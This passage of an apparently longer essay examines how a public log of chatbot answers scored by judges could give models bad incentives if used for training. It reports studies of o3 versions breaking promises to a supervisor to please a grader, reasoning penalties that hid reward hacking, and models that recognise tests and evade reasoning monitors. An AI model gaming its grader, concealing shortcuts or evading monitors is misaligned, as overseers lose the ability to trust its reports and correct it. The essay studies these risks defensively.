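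A different scoring rule can help, but its drawbacks are sometimes too great. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small. These rules penalise mistakes at some probabilities far more than at others, so a model trained on one might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. For three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a theoretical model that includes audits.

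Changing the training method may be easier. The provider could train each new version to match the last period's outcomes, treating those outcomes as fixed. If the first version gives each of a series of similar festivals a 50% chance of selling out, 55% of them will sell out. The next version announces 55%, and 58.5% sell out. After ten rounds the forecast is about 66%, close to the honest 67%. Rewarding the model for the score of each live forecast could instead teach it to announce 100%.

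A log also lets a provider seal a forecast by publishing a salted hash of it and revealing the text only after the event. Nobody could react to the forecast, so the ordinary Brier score would reward honesty again. But users would see the answer only after the event, when they no longer needed it, so sealing would work only for test questions.

### Do models aim at the grader?

All these incentives matter more if a model learns to seek whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 that OpenAI had saved during one training run, before any safety training. The test had three steps:

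1. The researchers made two copies of a version and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.
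3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader favored finished tasks, and 9% when they had taught it that the grader favored honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

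Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely on average across 14 sets of tasks, although the increase was small or uncertain on some sets. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, became much more sensitive to the grader after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

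These results are a warning for anyone who plans to train a model on a log's verdicts, but they don't show how a finished chatbot would respond. The versions of o3 had no safety training, the tests involved coding, and the documents stated the grader's preferences outright. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested.

The danger depends partly on the judge's mistakes. Suppose an automated judge accepts 36% of false claims, as EAVer did in the tests described earlier. If an accepted claim earns one point and a rejected one earns nothing, an invented claim earns 0.36 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A nine-point penalty for rejected claims would lower the average for an invented claim to −5.4 points. But if the model found a type of false claim that the judge accepted 95% of the time, each one would still earn 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5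 points on average, so training would make those claims more common.

### Penalties that hide the problem

A passage from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a penalty that hid behaviour without removing it. Google examined a small training run, separate from its products, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Words related to *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with such shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

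Judges would score a chatbot's logged answers and not its reasoning, so the result applies directly only if the provider also penalises the reasoning. But penalties could also affect what a chatbot admits in its answers. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I couldn't open the bank's website, so this date is from memory." If judges mark such answers down, training may remove the admission while the chatbot continues to answer from memory. Judges should score the date and never count the admission against the chatbot.

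### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In a separate review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is one commentator's impression.

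Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal that it has recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the question nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

This is a serious problem for a log of fixed public questions, which a model could easily learn to recognise. It matters less for a random sample of ordinary answers, because nothing in a question shows whether its answer will be sampled. The model could still treat every answer as if a judge might read it. That would be good where judges are reliable, but the model might behave worse where it recognised that its answers weren't logged, such as in the tools of a business customer whose data the provider doesn't store.

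### Keeping some scores out of training

The operators can keep a set of test questions secret from the provider, sending them through ordinary user accounts and replacing them regularly. They can also keep a second judge's verdicts secret.

Suppose the provider trains on judge A's verdicts, while an outside body withholds judge B's. Both judges rate the old version 90% accurate. After training, A rates the new version 96% accurate, but B rates it 91%. If each judge checked a separate random sample of 5,000 answers, chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about one point. Training has probably done more to make the answers acceptable to A than to make them true.

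This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Two automated judges built on the same model might both accept the same false claims, so B should use a different model or, for a smaller sample, human experts.

The provider should see B's total score for a version only after releasing that version. If it could check B's scores for 27 candidates and release the one with the highest score, as companies could do on Chatbot Arena, it would be selecting for B's mistakes as well as for luck.

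While B's verdicts are secret, outsiders can't challenge them and the provider can't use them to fix errors. The outside body should therefore publish the verdicts once the provider retires the version they cover, but report dangerous errors, such as a wrong drug dose, immediately. The provider would learn something from those reports, but that is better than leaving a dangerous error uncorrected.

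### When the log becomes training data

Developers train new models on text from the web, so a public log may affect models even if no provider uses its scores as rewards. Later models could learn which claims the judges accept, much as o3 learned about its grader from invented documents. Højmark and colleagues used about ten million tokens of text to describe each grader's preference about coding habits. A log that published 10,000 answers a day, at 170 words each, would produce that much text in less than a week. But the documents in that study were all about the same preference, and the researchers trained on them separately from other data. In ordinary training, a log would be a tiny part of the data, so its effect would probably be weaker.

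A model could also learn the errors that the log was meant to expose. Kalai and colleagues note that language models can repeat falsehoods from their training data. If a developer's software copied the claim that the governor opposed the September rate cut but missed the later entry marking it false, the log would have helped spread the mistake. The operators should publish a version for general readers that puts the latest verdict beside each claim, while leaving the original entries in the log unchanged.

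The log's operators could add a distinctive string of random characters to every page and ask developers to exclude any text containing it from their training data. Developers could ignore the request, but if a new model could complete the string from its first few characters, outsiders would have good evidence that its training data included the log. Failure to complete the string would prove little, because a model can learn from a page without memorising it. The operators would still need new test questions, since the training data of a model trained on the log in July might already include whether the bank cut rates by 30 June.
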